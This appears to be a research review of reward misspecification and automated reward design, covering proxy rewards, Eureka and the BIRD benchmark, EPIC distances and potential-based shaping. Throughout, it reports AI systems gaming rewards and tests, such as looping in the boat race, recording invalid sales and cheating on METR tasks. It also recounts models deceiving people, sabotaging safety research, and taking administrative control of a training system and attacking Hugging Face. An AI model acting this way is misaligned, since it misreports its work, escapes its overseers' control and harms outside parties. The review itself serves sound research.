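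Checking whether a proxy correlates with the true reward does not reliably reveal a flawed proxy. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 episodes, both early in training and at the point of highest proxy reward. It was usually strongly positive, even in environments where the true reward later fell, and was negative only for the merging task with average speed as the proxy. The correlation describes the agent's current behaviour, which optimisation then changes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small mathematical example of the same problem, in which training a language model on human preferences makes acceptable answers rarer although the reward looked predictive in the training data.

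Pan and colleagues then tested whether a program could recognise a bad policy without access to the true reward. Each detector measured how differently an unknown policy acted from a trusted policy, which people had checked, in the same situations. The score was the probability that the detector would rate a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. A detector based on the average difference in behaviour scored 89% on a traffic bottleneck but 45% on the COVID task, while one based on the range of differences scored 88% on the COVID task but 57% on a merging task.

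Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so the percentages are rough. A more basic problem is that a policy can differ from the trusted one because it is better. The detectors also relied on human specification, since someone had to approve the trusted policy first.

### Rewarding a means to an end

The proxies in these experiments were often visibly wrong when compared with the true reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a slight error can cause misalignment. They study rewards that combine what a person wants for its own sake with what the person wants only as a means to it.

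A hypothetical café robot earns a reward of 10 for each coffee it serves. The machine takes 99 steps to prepare a cup and serving takes one more, so a robot that serves each cup promptly averages 0.1 per step. The designer then adds a bonus of 0.2 for each step on which a cup is ready, because a ready cup is a good sign. Prompt service now averages about 0.102 per step, but if the robot stands beside a ready cup forever, its average approaches 0.2. The bonus is only 2% of the reward for a coffee, yet the best policy under the new reward never serves anyone, so its true return is zero. During training, the measured return could nearly double as the robot stopped serving coffee.

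Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable to this. First, high-reward states, such as serving coffee, can't occur often. Second, the agent can often occupy states, such as having the cup ready, that can lead to high reward but whose own reward is well below average.

Many of the experts in Booth and colleagues' grid-world study made the error of rewarding expected success before it arrived, because they graded each situation by how good it seemed. Marklund and colleagues argue that common methods for learning a reward from people tend to do the same, because they assign high reward to states from which a person expects good things later. Potential-based shaping would avoid the café problem, since it gives no reward for standing still.

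Some reward errors are much less dangerous than others. *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers language models trained on a learned reward with a penalty for straying from the original model. If the reward's errors are light-tailed, meaning very large errors are extremely rare, the best policy becomes more useful as the penalty shrinks. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward's average accuracy doesn't show which case applies, because the outcome depends on rare, very large errors.

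A flawed reward can also stall training even when no bad output gets the highest score. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), training may move towards a poor answer and stall there if that answer earns more than the model's current average but less than the best answer. In that case, the flawed reward rises at first while the true reward barely improves.

### The boat track with language models

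In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the AI Safety Gridworlds of Leike and colleagues into text. Each gridworld has an observed reward and a hidden score. The language model reads a map made of characters and chooses a move.

They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, with an algorithm that samples several attempts from the same start and reinforces those that do better than the rest. Before training, all four models did badly on both the observed reward and the hidden score. After training on the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned an observed reward of about 22, but their hidden score was close to 0 because they had learned to go back and forth over a single arrow tile.

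Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that writes out its reasoning, completed laps without training on the task. Its observed reward was 24 and its hidden score was 48. As on the original track, racing and going back and forth earn the same reward, here about 25 over 50 steps, so a loop that used only the return could barely distinguish them.

In a second environment, the models learned to take a shortcut that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. At 14 billion parameters, the observed reward reached about 40 and the hidden score about 25, although Çağatan and Zhao had to stop some of the largest runs before they fully converged.

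They attribute these failures to poor exploration. The models are competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once, and then they stop looking. Several standard remedies failed:

- finer credit for individual steps (tested on the shortcut task, not the boat race)
- a prompt that encouraged the model to explore, which only delayed the shortcut
- a history of ten past steps instead of two
- a bonus for varied outputs, which had no effect when small and produced incoherent text when large

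Insufficient exploration can't fully explain the boat race, though. Laps earn no more reward than going back and forth, so even a model that discovered laps would have had no incentive from the reward to continue them.

A low return can be misleading too. On an island map where the observed reward and the hidden score are the same, the smaller models headed for the water and drowned. Drowning quickly lost fewer points than wandering, so the training algorithm reinforced it. A reward-design loop that relied on this low return might have discarded a sound reward.

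Çağatan and Zhao also tested models without training them, but these tests are weaker evidence of deliberate gaming. The prompts gave the map and the available moves but no goal, so a model could fail because it didn't know what to aim for. When Qwen3-235B-Instruct was told to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that missing instructions are not the main problem, because 22 is still far below the 48 that the Thinking version reached without instructions. But those are different models, and one sentence about the aim improved the weaker one by 31 points.

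### Gaming after training

Language models also exploit flawed tests after training, when no reward is at stake. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measures this in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, the model must summarise several articles, one of which is missing, and the automatic check accepts any text of the right length. In the coding settings, one test accepts only a wrong answer, so a correct program can't pass every test.

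All the leading models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Newer models have since replaced these, and the ranking matters less for reward design than how training changes the rate of gaming. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models, the second of which had received reinforcement learning for reasoning, mostly on problems with automatic checks. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170% relative to the first model. The average rise was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones.

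Part of that increase may come from ability alone, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits or had produced a general style of reasoning that makes gaming more likely. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that gives some support to the first explanation. The study tested OpenAI's o3 on cases where human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences, and o3 increasingly followed the grader as training went on.

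More reasoning at test time had a smaller effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of six models. All six gamed more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning.

Telling a model to skip any impossible task cut invented summaries to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. Forbidding the specific exploit brought invalid sales close to zero. Both instructions worked less well in the coding settings. In an earlier test, run in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, changing the prompt made little difference. Rogero reports that the model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, in 70% when the prompt told it not to reward hack, and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

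The evidence is mixed on whether stronger language models cheat more, which would fit Pan and colleagues' results. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents' results on tests they could see with their results on hidden ones. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, and the shortfall on the hidden ones was larger for smaller models and grew with the amount of code. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts this with two other studies that found more cheating in more capable models, though GPT models were an exception in one and Claude models in the other. He is more confident that cheating has become more sophisticated. The form of the test probably matters too. A weak model may write code that happens to pass only the visible tests, while a stronger one may write better code but also be better at finding the answers.

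A model can pass a check by unintended means without tampering with it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes reasoning tasks in which models exploit assumptions built into the verifier about what counts as correct, so their outputs pass without the reasoning the designers wanted.

### When cheating changes the task score

A separate task score is the obvious alternative to an unreliable return, but METR had difficulty producing one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks to estimate a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up.

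METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. When METR counted the cheating attempts as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. Excluding those attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks and gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, which seems more likely to have softened such a finding than exaggerated it.

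All three calculations used the same model and the same attempts, but the result varied by a factor of about 24 depending on which successes people decided to count. A reward search that used this benchmark as its task score would also depend on that decision, and it would have used the highest figure if nobody had looked for cheating.

### Are most cases harmless?

Much of this behaviour has caused little damage and has often been easy to fix. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies caused no drop in true reward as networks grew. When OpenAI trained a model towards a "Nerdy" personality, the reward model scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Rogero recounts that later models trained on those answers and became fixated on them, which was more comic than dangerous. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy accept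 that most known examples are benign and that designers can usually repair the objective. They argue that this would no longer hold for sufficiently capable systems, a theoretical prediction that these experiments have not tested.

Models may also game a reward for innocent reasons. *Why do models task game* asks whether a model that hard-codes the answers to tests is following a crude rule of thumb or has misunderstood what the user wants. The cause matters for judging how dangerous the model is, but less for judging the reward, because the score is equally misleading either way.

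Easy repair is less reassuring than it seems, because someone has to notice the problem first. The instructions that nearly eliminated invalid sales worked because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had designed the exploit and knew exactly what to forbid. They point out that developers usually won't have a list of what to forbid. In most of the other cases, people recognised the failure by watching the agent's behaviour or by using a score it had not trained on.

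Fixes don't always work either. Rogero reports that when developers of the Qwen models blocked one way of getting the answers to a coding benchmark, the agents tried others. He also cites an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior in casual conversations but not in more complex tasks.

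In the most serious case so far, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training, at first to exchange messages and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI discovered this in early July 2026, when the activity crashed the system. It revoked the models' access, patched the weaknesses they had used and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to score better on the tests they were taking.

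## Selecting among candidate rewards by a task score

Automated reward design works best when people have already chosen a good task score. The search then only has to find a reward that leads a particular learner to a high score.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh and colleagues tried every candidate in their search space. To grade one candidate, they put a new agent in a randomly drawn environment, let it learn under that reward for a lifetime (75,000 steps in the food-and-water grid) and recorded its fitness. They averaged fitness over many lifetimes, repeated this for several learning rates and amounts of random exploration, and kept the best average.

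A second experiment, with 54,000 candidates, shows more clearly why a good reward can differ from the score. The grid now contained two boxes. A closed box always held food, but once the agent opened it, the box stayed half open for only one step before the food escaped, so the agent had to eat at once. Fitness increased only when the agent ate. In one version, however, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime.

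The best reward in that version gave a hungry agent −0.05 on most steps but only −0.01 when a box was half open, which was enough to make opening boxes worthwhile. The agent practised opening them throughout the first half of its life, when there was nothing to eat, so it already knew how when food appeared after step 10,000. Agents whose reward depended only on eating had to discover the connection between boxes and food after that point.

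Singh and colleagues measured a fitness of zero for every candidate reward over the first 10,000 steps. If they had stopped there, the score could not have distinguished the best reward from the worst, so a sound task score also has to cover a long enough period.

With unlimited experience, these agents would eventually have found the best policy for whatever reward they received, so rewarding fitness directly would have been fine. A different reward helps because the agents are limited. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that, in general, a well-chosen internal reward can help a limited agent serve its designer's goals. This helps explain why Booth and colleagues' rankings of rewards changed with the learning algorithm.

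Exhaustive search is impractical if the reward is a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, adjust such a network by gradient while the agent learns. The environment's own reward (the extrinsic reward) serves as the task score, and the network adds an intrinsic reward to it. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\eta$ for those of the intrinsic reward, each cycle makes two updates:

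$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \, \nabla_\theta J^{\text{ex+in}}(\theta), \qquad \eta' = \eta + \beta \, \nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{ex}} \, \nabla_\eta \theta'$$

Here $J^{\text{ex}}$ is the expected extrinsic return, $J^{\text{ex+in}}$ is the expected return with the intrinsic reward included, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The first update moves the policy towards more total reward. The second uses the chain rule to calculate how a small change in the intrinsic reward would have affected the extrinsic return by altering the new policy. It then changes the intrinsic reward in the direction that raises the extrinsic return.

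Adding a learned intrinsic reward beat ordinary training on all 15 Atari games Zheng and colleagues tested, by more than 10% on nine of them. However, they reported the best of several settings for each game, while the ordinary agent kept its default settings. Their tests on simulated walking robots are fairer because they did not tune the method for each robot. The agent received its extrinsic reward only every 20 steps, and the learned reward helped on four of five robots and hurt on the fifth. When they trained the policy on the intrinsic reward alone, it did about as well on three robots, better on one and worse on one. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) extends the approach to rewards that guide an agent through its whole lifetime, using many new agents and tasks.

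None of these methods checks whether the score measures the intended task. If the extrinsic reward were the CoastRunners points, the second update would favour any intrinsic reward that helped the boat collect more points in the lagoon.

### Eureka's loop

Gradient methods need access to the inside of the learning algorithm, and they produce a reward that people can't easily read. A language model can write a reward as ordinary code instead, and the search only has to run the training and record some numbers. Eureka, the system that Ma and colleagues built on GPT-4 in 2023, works like this:

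1. A script extracts the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and the actions, and leaves out any existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code with a description of the task and some general advice on formatting.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently. Some fail to run, but in every environment that Ma and colleagues tested, the first batch contained at least one working program.
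3. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each working program.
4. The task score ranks the policies. Eureka keeps the reward that produced the best one and discards the rest.
5. Each program reports the components of its reward separately, so the system can record their values at intervals during training, along with the task score. Ma and colleagues call this summary a reward reflection.
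6. GPT-4 reads the surviving reward and its summary, then writes 16 revised versions.

A search repeats this for five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task, or up to 400 trained policies.

The revisions can change a number, change the form of a term or add a term. In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. An early version, as printed, added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand earned more reward by keeping its fingers away. A revision replaced this with a term that grows as the fingers approach, and another penalised spinning the object too fast. A task score can easily expose an error like the first, because a hand that avoids the object will seldom turn it correctly.

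*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which introduced the BIRD benchmark, describes one round of Eureka on a simulated robot arm that must press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed the checks for coding errors, and the researchers trained one policy on each for a million steps. The policy trained on the best reward, A, pressed the button in 89% of test episodes, while the one trained on the worst, H, never pressed it. Eureka kept A and gave the model a record of how A's components, including those for reaching, pressing and centring, had changed during training. The model then revised A.

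The same model wrote all eight rewards from the same task description, so its understanding of the task was not enough to guarantee a usable reward. The success rate puts all eight policies on one scale, but their returns can't be used to rank them because each reward has its own units. Multiplying a reward by ten, for example, multiplies its return by ten without improving the policy.

But a single training run is a noisy test of a reward, so the top score in a batch is partly luck. In the main comparison on BIRD, the researchers therefore retrained with each search's final reward before grading it.

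### Eureka against rewards written by experts

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, and compared its rewards with those written by the benchmarks' designers. They reported that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or exceeded the human rewards on all nine tasks in one suite and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

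For the suite of nine, whose scores have different units, Ma and colleagues used

$$\frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{Sparse}}{|\text{Human} - \text{Sparse}|},$$

where each term is the task score that a policy reaches, and "Sparse" means a policy trained directly on the task score. A value of 0 means that the generated reward worked no better than using the score itself as the reward. A value of 1 means that it matched the human reward, at least where the human reward beat the score.

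The benchmarks' designers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. But Eureka could try hundreds of rewards and select among them using the same score that was later used in the comparison. The designers may also have wanted qualities that the score left out. In Eureka's running task, for example, people preferred a somewhat slower humanoid that had learned from human feedback.

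Three further tests looked at what made Eureka work:

- Ma and colleagues compared two rounds of 16 candidates with a single round of 32. The two rounds did better on both suites, so revision added something beyond more attempts.
- Without the component values, leaving only the task score as feedback, the average normalised score on the suite of nine fell by 28.6%. The loss was much greater on tasks with many moving parts.
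- GPT-3.5, a weaker model, produced worse rewards than GPT-4 but still matched or exceeded the human rewards on most of the nine tasks.

Eureka also beat an earlier system that could only set the parameters of reward terms written in advance. It did so after one round, before any revision, even though the earlier system could use pieces of the human rewards. The freedom to write new terms evidently mattered.

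These results date from 2023 and used GPT-4, which is now an old model. Later methods kept most of Eureka's loop and added other ways to search, but each was tested in its own experiments, which made it hard to tell which additions helped.

### Six methods with equal budgets

BIRD runs many of these methods in the same software, with the same learning algorithm within each task suite and the same training budget wherever possible. The main comparison covers six published methods on 21 tasks: ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, five MuJoCo tasks with simple simulated bodies, four Assistax care tasks such as feeding, and two humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. The researchers repeated each search ten times on Meta-World and MuJoCo and five times on the other suites.

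| Method | What carries over to the next round | What ranks the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | The best reward | Task score |
| REvolve | Several separate populations of rewards, whose members mutate and combine | Task score |
| RF-Agent | A search tree of the rewards tried so far | Task score |
| R* | The best reward, with components borrowed from earlier ones | Task score |
| CARD | A single reward, revised each time | Nothing |
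| RDA | The best reward | A vision-language model's rating |

CARD writes one reward per round and, when possible, rejects any that fails to rank stored successes above stored failures. It received about a tenth as much training as the other methods and was run on only two suites. The version of REvolve in BIRD uses a task score instead of the original's human preferences.

REvolve did best on three of the four suites and came second to RDA on HumanoidBench. Among the other methods, none consistently beat another by more than the statistical uncertainty. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than its small budget would suggest. Later rounds brought smaller gains than early ones. The researchers think this is because most rewards were weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjusted the weights.

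The Meta-World and MuJoCo experiments were deliberately run with a modest learning algorithm, because a stronger one can solve several Meta-World tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which hides the differences between candidates. Reward search may therefore matter less as learning algorithms improve, at least for tasks of this difficulty.

The type of task score in the table differs across benchmark suites. On Meta-World, it was the benchmark's own test of success. On the other suites, the methods ranked candidates by their return under the reference reward, so selection passes on any fault in that reward, such as HumanoidBench's high reward for hopping backwards.

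### Four design choices out of thirty

The BIRD researchers also tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied. They used nine tasks with five repetitions of each search. To compare tasks with different scales, they divided the change in score by the standard deviation of the original methods' scores on that task. Only four choices clearly helped:

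- ranking candidates by task success
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- letting the model see the last four turns of its conversation
- evaluating the version of each policy that earned the highest return under its own reward, instead of the last version

The first supports the idea that a search benefits from a direct measure of the task. The last is more surprising because it uses own return, which needs no task score. Own return can't compare two different rewards, but here it compares versions of one policy under the same reward, so the units match. Selecting by return also helps when a policy gets worse late in training, a common problem in reinforcement learning. But it depends on the reward being roughly right. With a misspecified reward like those in Pan and colleagues' experiments, the version with the highest return could be the one that games the reward most.

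The other 26 choices showed no clear benefit, including some that sound useful, such as giving the model the environment's source code or advice on writing rewards. Feedback on individual reward components was also among them, although removing Eureka's component summaries had reduced its performance by 28.6% in the original experiments. The two tests used different tasks, learning algorithms and language models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Dividing the candidates into two populations also showed no clear benefit, although REvolve, which uses several populations, did best in the main comparison.

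The finding of "no clear benefit" is weak because nine tasks and five repetitions could easily miss a modest effect. With 30 tests at the usual 95% level, chance alone would produce about one apparent improvement, so one of the four found might not be real. Still, the researchers combined a handful of simple choices into a new method, ERA-S, which ranks candidates by a task score. ERA-S came first overall, and an otherwise identical version without access to the score came second.

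### Many candidates or many rounds

A search with a fixed budget can generate many candidate rewards at once or revise a few of them many times. The BIRD paper compares these options by giving Eureka 80 candidates per search on the ten Meta-World tasks and varying the split, from one candidate per round for 80 rounds, to two per round for 40 rounds, and so on up to all 80 in a single round. With a single round, the language model gets no feedback, and the search only selects the candidate with the highest task score.

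With the first 16 candidates, dividing them into rounds differently made little difference on seven of the ten tasks. On three harder tasks (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up an object and placing it), one round of 16 did worst and more rounds did better. With all 80 candidates, a single round did about as well as ten rounds of eight. Averaged over the ten tasks, both had success rates about 0.01 higher than five rounds of 16, a difference within the uncertainty. Going from large rounds to small ones, or from small to large, also made little difference.

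A simple calculation makes this less puzzling. If each new candidate has a probability $p$ of being good enough, the chance that a batch of $K$ contains at least one good candidate is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

If each candidate has probability $p = 0.05$ of being good, the chance of getting at least one good candidate is 56% with 16 candidates and 98% with 80. Revision helps by raising $p$, which matters most when the batch is small or the task is hard. With a large enough batch, a mediocre designer and a reliable score can do nearly as well. If $p$ is zero, for instance because the model has misunderstood the task, a larger batch won't help.

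This also fits the 2023 result, in which two rounds of 16 beat one round of 32. Those batches were smaller, and the weaker model probably wrote fewer good rewards on its first attempt.

So on these tasks, much of the improvement in a reward search can come from selection alone. The language model doesn't need to identify why a reward failed, provided that it writes enough different rewards and the score ranks a good one highest. This greater reliance on the score makes its faults more dangerous. The same formula gives the chance that a batch contains a reward whose policy exploits the score. If such rewards make up 1% of the candidates, a batch of 16 includes at least one about 15% of the time, and a batch of 80 about 55% of the time. Selection will then pick that reward if its policy scores higher than policies that do the task as intended.

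### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A search that improves the policies might also bring the rewards closer to the reference reward. Testing this requires a measure of how different two rewards are.

Subtracting one reward from another doesn't reliably show whether they favor the same policies. Suppose one reward gives 1 for pressing the button, and another gives 10 for the same thing plus the change in the arm's closeness to the button. The numbers differ at almost every step, yet both rewards have the same best policies, because the extra term is a form of shaping that doesn't change which policies are best. A small difference can also be misleading. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward shrunk to a tiny fraction of its size differs very little from its own negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

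Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that avoids both problems. It first removes the effect of potential-based shaping by converting each reward $R$ to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The average is over states $S$ and $S'$ and actions $A$, all drawn independently. If a designer shaped the reward with a potential, raising the potential of state $s$ lowers the first term, $R(s,a,s')$, but raises $-R(s,A,S')$ by the same amount, so the changes cancel. The potential of $s'$ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any constant added to every reward.

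The second step calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

Multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change its correlation with another reward. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, and exact opposites have a distance of 1. Uncorrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92.

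Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising one instead of the other, if the sample covers the transitions that matter. The limit is loose because one of its factors is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for a typical discount factor of 0.99. It also applies only to optimal policies, which trained robots rarely have, and *STARC* shows that EPIC gives no such guarantee for policies in general.

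A large distance doesn't prove that a reward is bad. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can prove this for every environment. In an extreme case, where the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next, every policy earns the same return and the choice of reward makes no difference.

### Better policies without a closer reward

The BIRD paper measured the EPIC distance between the reference reward and the best reward of each round. The experiments covered Eureka, RDA, CARD and a method originally designed for the racing game Gran Turismo, with ten searches per task on the ten Meta-World tasks and four MuJoCo tasks.

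| | Meta-World | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the reference reward | About 0.2 for three methods, 0.3 for Gran Turismo | 0.3 to 0.45 |
| Distance of random rewards | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Change over five rounds | A slight rise for every method, at most 0.06 | Eureka +0.06, RDA +0.08, Gran Turismo flat, CARD −0.10 |
| Correlation between distance and rank by task score | −0.08 | +0.08 |

The rewards were fairly close to the reference from the start, and five rounds of revision did not generally bring them closer. On Meta-World, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in ten. CARD's improvement on MuJoCo came mainly from two tasks on which its first rewards were almost as far from the reference as random ones. The policies improved over the same rounds, and rewards closer to the reference did not generally produce higher scores.

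The initial closeness came from the task description, the information about the environment and the language model's prior knowledge, since there were no training results yet. That prior knowledge might include the reference rewards. The benchmarks are public, and the researchers acknowledge that information about the tasks may have leaked into the models.

The later rounds seem to improve how well an agent learns from the reward. Like the best rewards in Singh and colleagues' experiments, a generated reward can help a particular learner find the button without more closely matching the value the benchmark designer gave each step. Ma and colleagues saw a cruder version of this in 2023. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones but produced better policies, and a few correlated negatively and still did much better. The correlation was lowest on the hardest tasks,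 perhaps because the human rewards left the most room for improvement there.

EPIC may also miss some of what improved. It removes potential-based shaping by design, but a change in shaping can speed up learning considerably. Shaping can't be the whole explanation, because a change in shaping alone would have left the distance unchanged, and on several tasks the distance rose. The researchers also sampled transitions from policies that were already competent. A term that guides an unskilled policy towards the button might have little effect in the states a skilled policy visits.

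The standard form also pairs states at random, so it evaluates rewards on jumps the robot could never make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for this, because a learned reward can be inaccurate on transitions unlike those in its training data. Reward code has no training data, but a term that estimates speed from two successive positions could still return absurd values for an impossible jump. The small changes in distance are therefore less convincing than the overall pattern.

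The distance can rise without any movement away from the intended objective, because the reference reward is itself one designer's attempt at a reward an agent can learn from. The Meta-World reference consists of shaped terms for reaching, grasping and placing, and many other rewards could lead to the same successful behaviour. A designer who only needs a good policy in one environment has little reason to match the reference.

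An error that the task score misses may matter more if someone reuses the reward elsewhere. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. As long as the agent can reach A, it behaves perfectly and the reward gets a perfect task score. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the person likes least. Selecting by task score doesn't correct the order of B and C, because the agent never has to choose between them during training.

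## Revising a reward from training statistics

Selection can discard a bad reward, but a person or a language model still has to work out what went wrong and write the next one. Some edits only help the agent learn the behaviour the reward already favours, while others change which behaviour earns the highest return. A designer trying to help the agent learn can easily change the goal by mistake, and the return may rise either way.

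### Bonuses that cancel out

Potential-based shaping is the best-understood way to help an agent learn without changing the goal. The designer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, and each move from $s$ to $s'$ earns the agent an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps almost all of this cancels, because the agent gains each state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving:

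$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every episode ends in a state with potential zero, the only remaining term is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999.

Suppose an agent has to fetch a key, and the designer gives a potential of 0.2 to every state in which the agent holds the key and zero to all other states. With a discount factor of 0.99, picking up the key adds 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 to the reward. Dropping it on the next step subtracts 0.2, which discounting reduces to 0.198, so the agent gains nothing by doing both. If the designer instead gave a plain bonus of 0.2 for every pick-up, an agent that picked up the key and dropped it a hundred times would collect 20, before discounting.

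This kind of shaping cannot correct a wrong objective, because it preserves the best policy of whatever reward it is added to. If OpenAI had added a potential-based term to the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon would have remained as good a strategy as before. Correcting the objective requires changing the best policy, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover changes that do so.

Language models seldom write potentials. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines the rewards that language models write for small grid worlds. The better ones mostly give a one-time bonus for each milestone, such as 0.2 for first picking up the key and 0.25 for first opening the door. This is close to a potential if the state also records which milestones the agent has passed. It isn't exact, because the bonuses ignore the discount factor and the agent keeps them when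 the episode ends. But the bonuses in this example add up to at most 0.45, however long the agent plays.

### Walking in circles for 0.02 a step

In DoorKey, a task from the MiniGrid collection of grid worlds, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The agent ordinarily receives a reward only for reaching the goal. One reward that a language model wrote for the 8 × 8 map added 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles, so it accumulated a high reward but solved the task about 5% of the time.

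Comparing the bonus with the goal reward shows why. In MiniGrid's standard settings, an episode on this map lasts up to 640 steps, and reaching the goal after $n$ steps earns a reward of $1 - 0.9n/640$. Suppose a competent agent needs 30 steps, 20 of them forward moves.

| Behaviour | Forward bonus | Goal reward | Total | Total, discounted at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task in 30 steps | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.36 | 1.06 |
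| Tight circles, a turn after every forward step | 6.40 | 0 | 6.40 | 1.00 |
| Wide laps, three forward steps per turn | 9.60 | 0 | 9.60 | 1.50 |

Wang and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so the last column is the one that applies to their agent. There, wide laps earn more than solving the task, and tight circles earn almost as much as solving it. Circling is also far easier to discover, because an untrained agent earns the forward bonus from its first episode but almost never reaches the goal.

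Whether a bonus is too large depends on the learner's settings. Halving the bonus to 0.01 would make solving the task worth more than the laps, 0.89 to 0.75. But if the designer then raised the discount factor to 0.999, the laps would again be worth more, about 3.5 to 1.1.

### Three alarms

Wang and colleagues argue that revising such rewards is a form of debugging. In their main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward, and an agent trained on it in a 500-episode trial. If the agent succeeded in at least 95% of the episodes, the search stopped. Otherwise, a program applied three rules to the results and passed any warning to the model, which then revised the reward. This could happen up to three times. The final reward then received a full training run of 3,000 episodes.

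- *Reward hacking:* the mean reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%.
- *Shaping too weak:* the mean reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%.
- *Plateau:* the success rate is between 10% and 70% and has improved by less than 5 points after more than 1,000 episodes.

The plateau rule could never fire because the trials were too short. The hacking alarm, which is meant to catch the circling agent, needs a success flag as well as the return. A good policy also earns a high mean reward, so without the flag the alarm would go off whenever training went well. Someone had to program the definition of success in MiniGrid, so this loop uses training feedback only in the loose sense.

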